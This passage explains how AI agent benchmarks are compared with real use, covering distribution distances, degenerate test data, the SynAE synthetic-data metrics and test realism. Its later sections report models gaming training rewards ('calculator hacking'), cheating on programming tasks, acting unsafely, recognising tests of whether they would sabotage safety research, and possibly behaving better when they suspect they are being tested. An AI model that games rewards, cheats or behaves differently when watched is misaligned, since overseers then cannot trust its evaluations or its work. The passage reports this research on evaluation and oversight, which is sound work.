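Benchmark tasks are also spread unevenly across skills. They mostly involve getting information and working with computers, and very few involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues put getting information at 3.1% of employment and working with computers at 2.4%. These percentages weight each skill by its importance in every occupation, so they are not shares of workers. An even split among the 41 skills would give each one 2.4%, which means both skills are about as important as the average skill, or more so.

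These counts measure how many tasks exist, regardless of how much developers rely on them. SWE-bench contributes 300 tasks to the sample, and ColBench, a benchmark of automatically generated tasks, contributes 860.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues draw three principles for designers from this:

- **Coverage.** Designers should choose neglected fields with a lot of digital work, such as management and law, or spread their tasks over many fields and skills.
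- **Realism and complexity.** Real jobs combine several activities, but 27% of the benchmark tasks need only one skill. A program that generates tasks should start from combinations found in real work instead of an abstract template.
- **Granular evaluation.** Agents succeed less often as tasks involve more steps, and a single pass or fail doesn't show where they went wrong. Designers could score intermediate steps as well, using recordings of people doing the task to decide what those steps are.

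A benchmark could satisfy the first principle and still have degenerate data, because GPT-5 read only the instructions. The refund task gets the same place in both trees whether the shop's database holds 4,000 orders or one.

### Whether employment is the right yardstick

Employment is a sensible measure for a government that wants to know how much of the economy agents might change. Total pay may be a better one for an investor, and by that measure the neglect of management looks worse. But a company that wants to know how well an agent will serve its current users needs a benchmark with the mix of tasks those users bring. If programmers use agents far more than managers do, a benchmark that is mostly programming may suit that company well. Usage records have survivorship bias, though, because people stop asking for what an agent does badly.

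In *RealClawBench*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 76,155 sessions with OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands in a user's workspace. From these sessions they built 281 test tasks with roughly the same mix of work. About 31% of the tasks are questions about data or code, 22% are code repairs, 20% ask for a new file, 17% involve building a project and 9% involve running commands.

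A benchmark that matched the distribution of US employment would be a poor guide for these users. However, they all worked for the organisation that ran this copy of OpenClaw, so the figures can't show how people in other jobs use agents. The figures are most useful for checking whether a benchmark in the right field contains the right tasks.

### Measuring the distance between a test and real use

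A common way to compare two mixes is the total variation distance. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of category *i* in the test and *q*<sub>*i*</sub> its share in real use, the distance is

½ Σ |*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>|

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two have no category in common. Suppose 70% of the tool calls in a test read data and 30% write it, while a deployed agent's calls are 40% reads and 60% writes. The distance is

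½ (|0.70 − 0.40| + |0.30 − 0.60|) = 0.30

To make the test match, its designers would have to replace 30% of the calls, turning reads into writes.

The score in the test also can't differ from the score in real use by more than the distance, as long as the agent does equally well on each category in both places. For example, an agent that gets 90% of reads and 50% of writes right gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% of the calls right in the test, but 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66% in real use. The 12-point difference is the distance, 0.30, times the 40-point gap between reads and writes.

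Lv and colleagues calculated this distance between their 76,155 sessions and several benchmarks, using task categories instead of tool calls. They repeated the calculation with 11,638 later sessions that they had not used to build their own benchmark.

| Benchmark | What agents do in it | Distance from the original sessions | Distance from the later sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | Tasks rebuilt from the sessions | 0.271 | 0.263 |
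| Claw-Eval | Other tasks for OpenClaw | 0.538 | 0.621 |
| SWE-bench | Resolve reported software problems | 0.804 | 0.823 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work on a command line | 0.971 | 0.978 |
| WebArena | Use websites | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SWE-bench is a programming benchmark and these users mostly did programming work, yet four fifths of its tasks would have to change category for its mix of tasks to match theirs. A comparison by occupation would miss this difference because it would put both under computing. WebArena's distance of 1 means only that none of its tasks fit the categories found in the OpenClaw sessions. Its tasks may still be realistic for people who use an agent to browse the web.

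The result also depends on how finely the researchers divide the tasks. Lv and colleagues also report the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure that runs from 0 to 1. For the same 281 tasks and 76,155 sessions, it is 0.029 when they sort tasks into broad types but 0.146 in their comparison with other benchmarks, presumably because that comparison used finer categories. A distance is therefore hard to interpret without the list of categories used to calculate it.

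A large distance between a benchmark and real use is not always a fault, either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The collections differed measurably from the real queries, but a test of how a model handles attacks should differ from ordinary conversation. A fairer comparison would use real attacks, but according to the paper, there is no known large public collection of them.

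### A perfect match with degenerate data

Suppose the online shop's designers fix their mix of tool calls. In each new task, a correct agent looks up the customer and the order, then issues a refund, closes the complaint and records the reason. That is two reads and three writes, so the distance from real use falls from 0.30 to zero.

However, the test database may still contain only one order, and the refund tool may report success for any order number. Reads and writes are then both much easier in the test than in the real shop, so the limit on the difference between the scores no longer applies. The agent from the earlier example might get every call right in the test but only 66% right in the real shop.

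Counting finer categories would help a little. For example, separating searches that return one record from searches that return hundreds would expose the tiny database. But the designers would have to suspect the fault before they could choose a category that reveals it.

### Comparing whole records of agent runs

Companies often replace real conversations with synthetic ones because the originals contain private information. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader set of measurements for checking the replacements. It uses four groups of metrics to score a synthetic dataset on validity (whether the recorded actions fulfil the request), fidelity (how closely the data resembles the real data) and diversity (how much its samples differ).

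| Group | Examples of what SynAE measures |
|---|---|
| Instructions and replies | Their length and topic, and whether each reply fits the message before it |
| Tool calls | Which tools appear, how many calls there are and which tool follows which |
| Final outputs | What share of synthetic outputs resemble a real one, and the reverse |
| Results for agents | Whether agents succeed as often on both datasets and rank in the same order |

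By default, SynAE uses a language model to judge validity. On 100 samples, the model's agreement with human judges was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For diversity, SynAE uses the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of different samples in a dataset. The score is 1 if all the samples are identical and equals the size of the dataset if they have nothing in common.

Wang, Maddi and colleagues tested SynAE by deliberately damaging data and checking whether its scores changed. Their "real" data came from three existing benchmarks, so the experiments measure how well SynAE detects departures from a benchmark, not from production traces. In one experiment they replaced correct tool calls and outputs with wrong ones, and the validity score fell almost exactly in proportion to the share replaced.

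In another experiment, they blanked out parts of the instructions in T1, a set of 225 conversations about tourist attractions, and had a model fill the gaps. With 90% blanked out, only 24% of the outputs still resembled real ones. But the instructions' Vendi score, which measures diversity, rose from 9.8 to 25.0, so judging by diversity alone would have favored the damaged data.

The most relevant test for degenerate data was a dataset made from a single T1 conversation, copied over and over. Several metrics caught it. The Vendi score of the instructions dropped to 1, and only 0.4% of the real outputs had a close match in the synthetic data. Other metrics missed it:

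- The total variation distance between the tools used in the real and synthetic data was only 0.094.
- The Vendi score of the tool calls was 5.6, higher than the 2.9 of the real data, presumably because a small model had written new tool calls for each copy.
- Three agents ranked in the same order as on the real data. With only three agents, two unrelated rankings agree one time in six.

The same trick on BFCL, a benchmark with tasks ranging from file operations to travel booking, gave a tool distance of 0.912. T1's conversations use much the same tools, so one conversation can represent the rest on that measure. A low distance is therefore weak evidence when the real data has little variety in the category being compared.

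Synthetic data can also make a test harder. Wang, Maddi and colleagues generated new T1 conversations with Nvidia's NeMo software. One agent's success rate fell from 96% on the original tasks to 64% on the synthetic ones at one setting and 30% at another. Swapping keywords to add variety could make a conversation inconsistent. After "art attractions" became "sporting attractions" in a request, the next reply might still ask whether the user preferred museums or concerts. Diversity rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but validity fell from 1.0 to 0.82.

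SynAE examines the record of a conversation, not the environment behind it. Wang, Maddi and colleagues leave interactive environments to future work. If Dana's refund takes one search and one refund call, the record looks the same whether the search covered 4,000 orders or one. SynAE would also miss files that an agent could have opened but didn't, although WorkWorlds found that having to search among such files lowers scores.

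### Real requests with simulated tools

Testers who have real conversations can reuse them directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release.

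For GPT-5.4, their largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the model's training rewards. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, they also replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. They found that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the live one, such as tools that didn't behave as they do in production. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The requests were real and recent, so comparing requests alone would have given little warning of these errors.

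### When artificial data gives a test away

In a safety test, unrealistic data may also lead a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily a model can tell simulated coding tests from real use. They used Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the software tools, while another model is tested. A third model then compared a record of the test with a record of a real session and picked the one it thought was the test. It chose wrongly in 4.6% of pairs. This rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the first model real instructions, tool definitions and code. If the tests were indistinguishable from real use, the third model would choose wrongly in 50% of pairs.

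The more realistic tests made the result more trustworthy but did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on its programming task. Other models may react differently. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This is only a correlation, and the study found no systematic effect of such suspicions on the outcome.

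Realistic data can't remove every clue, because the situation itself may be unusual. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a more realistic version of Petri for coding. When it simulated ordinary programming work, the best model could tell the simulation from real sessions only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, models still recognised the test easily, often because the stakes were so high. Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of suspicion does less harm to a test, since a model would probably also suspect a test if it met the same situation in real use.
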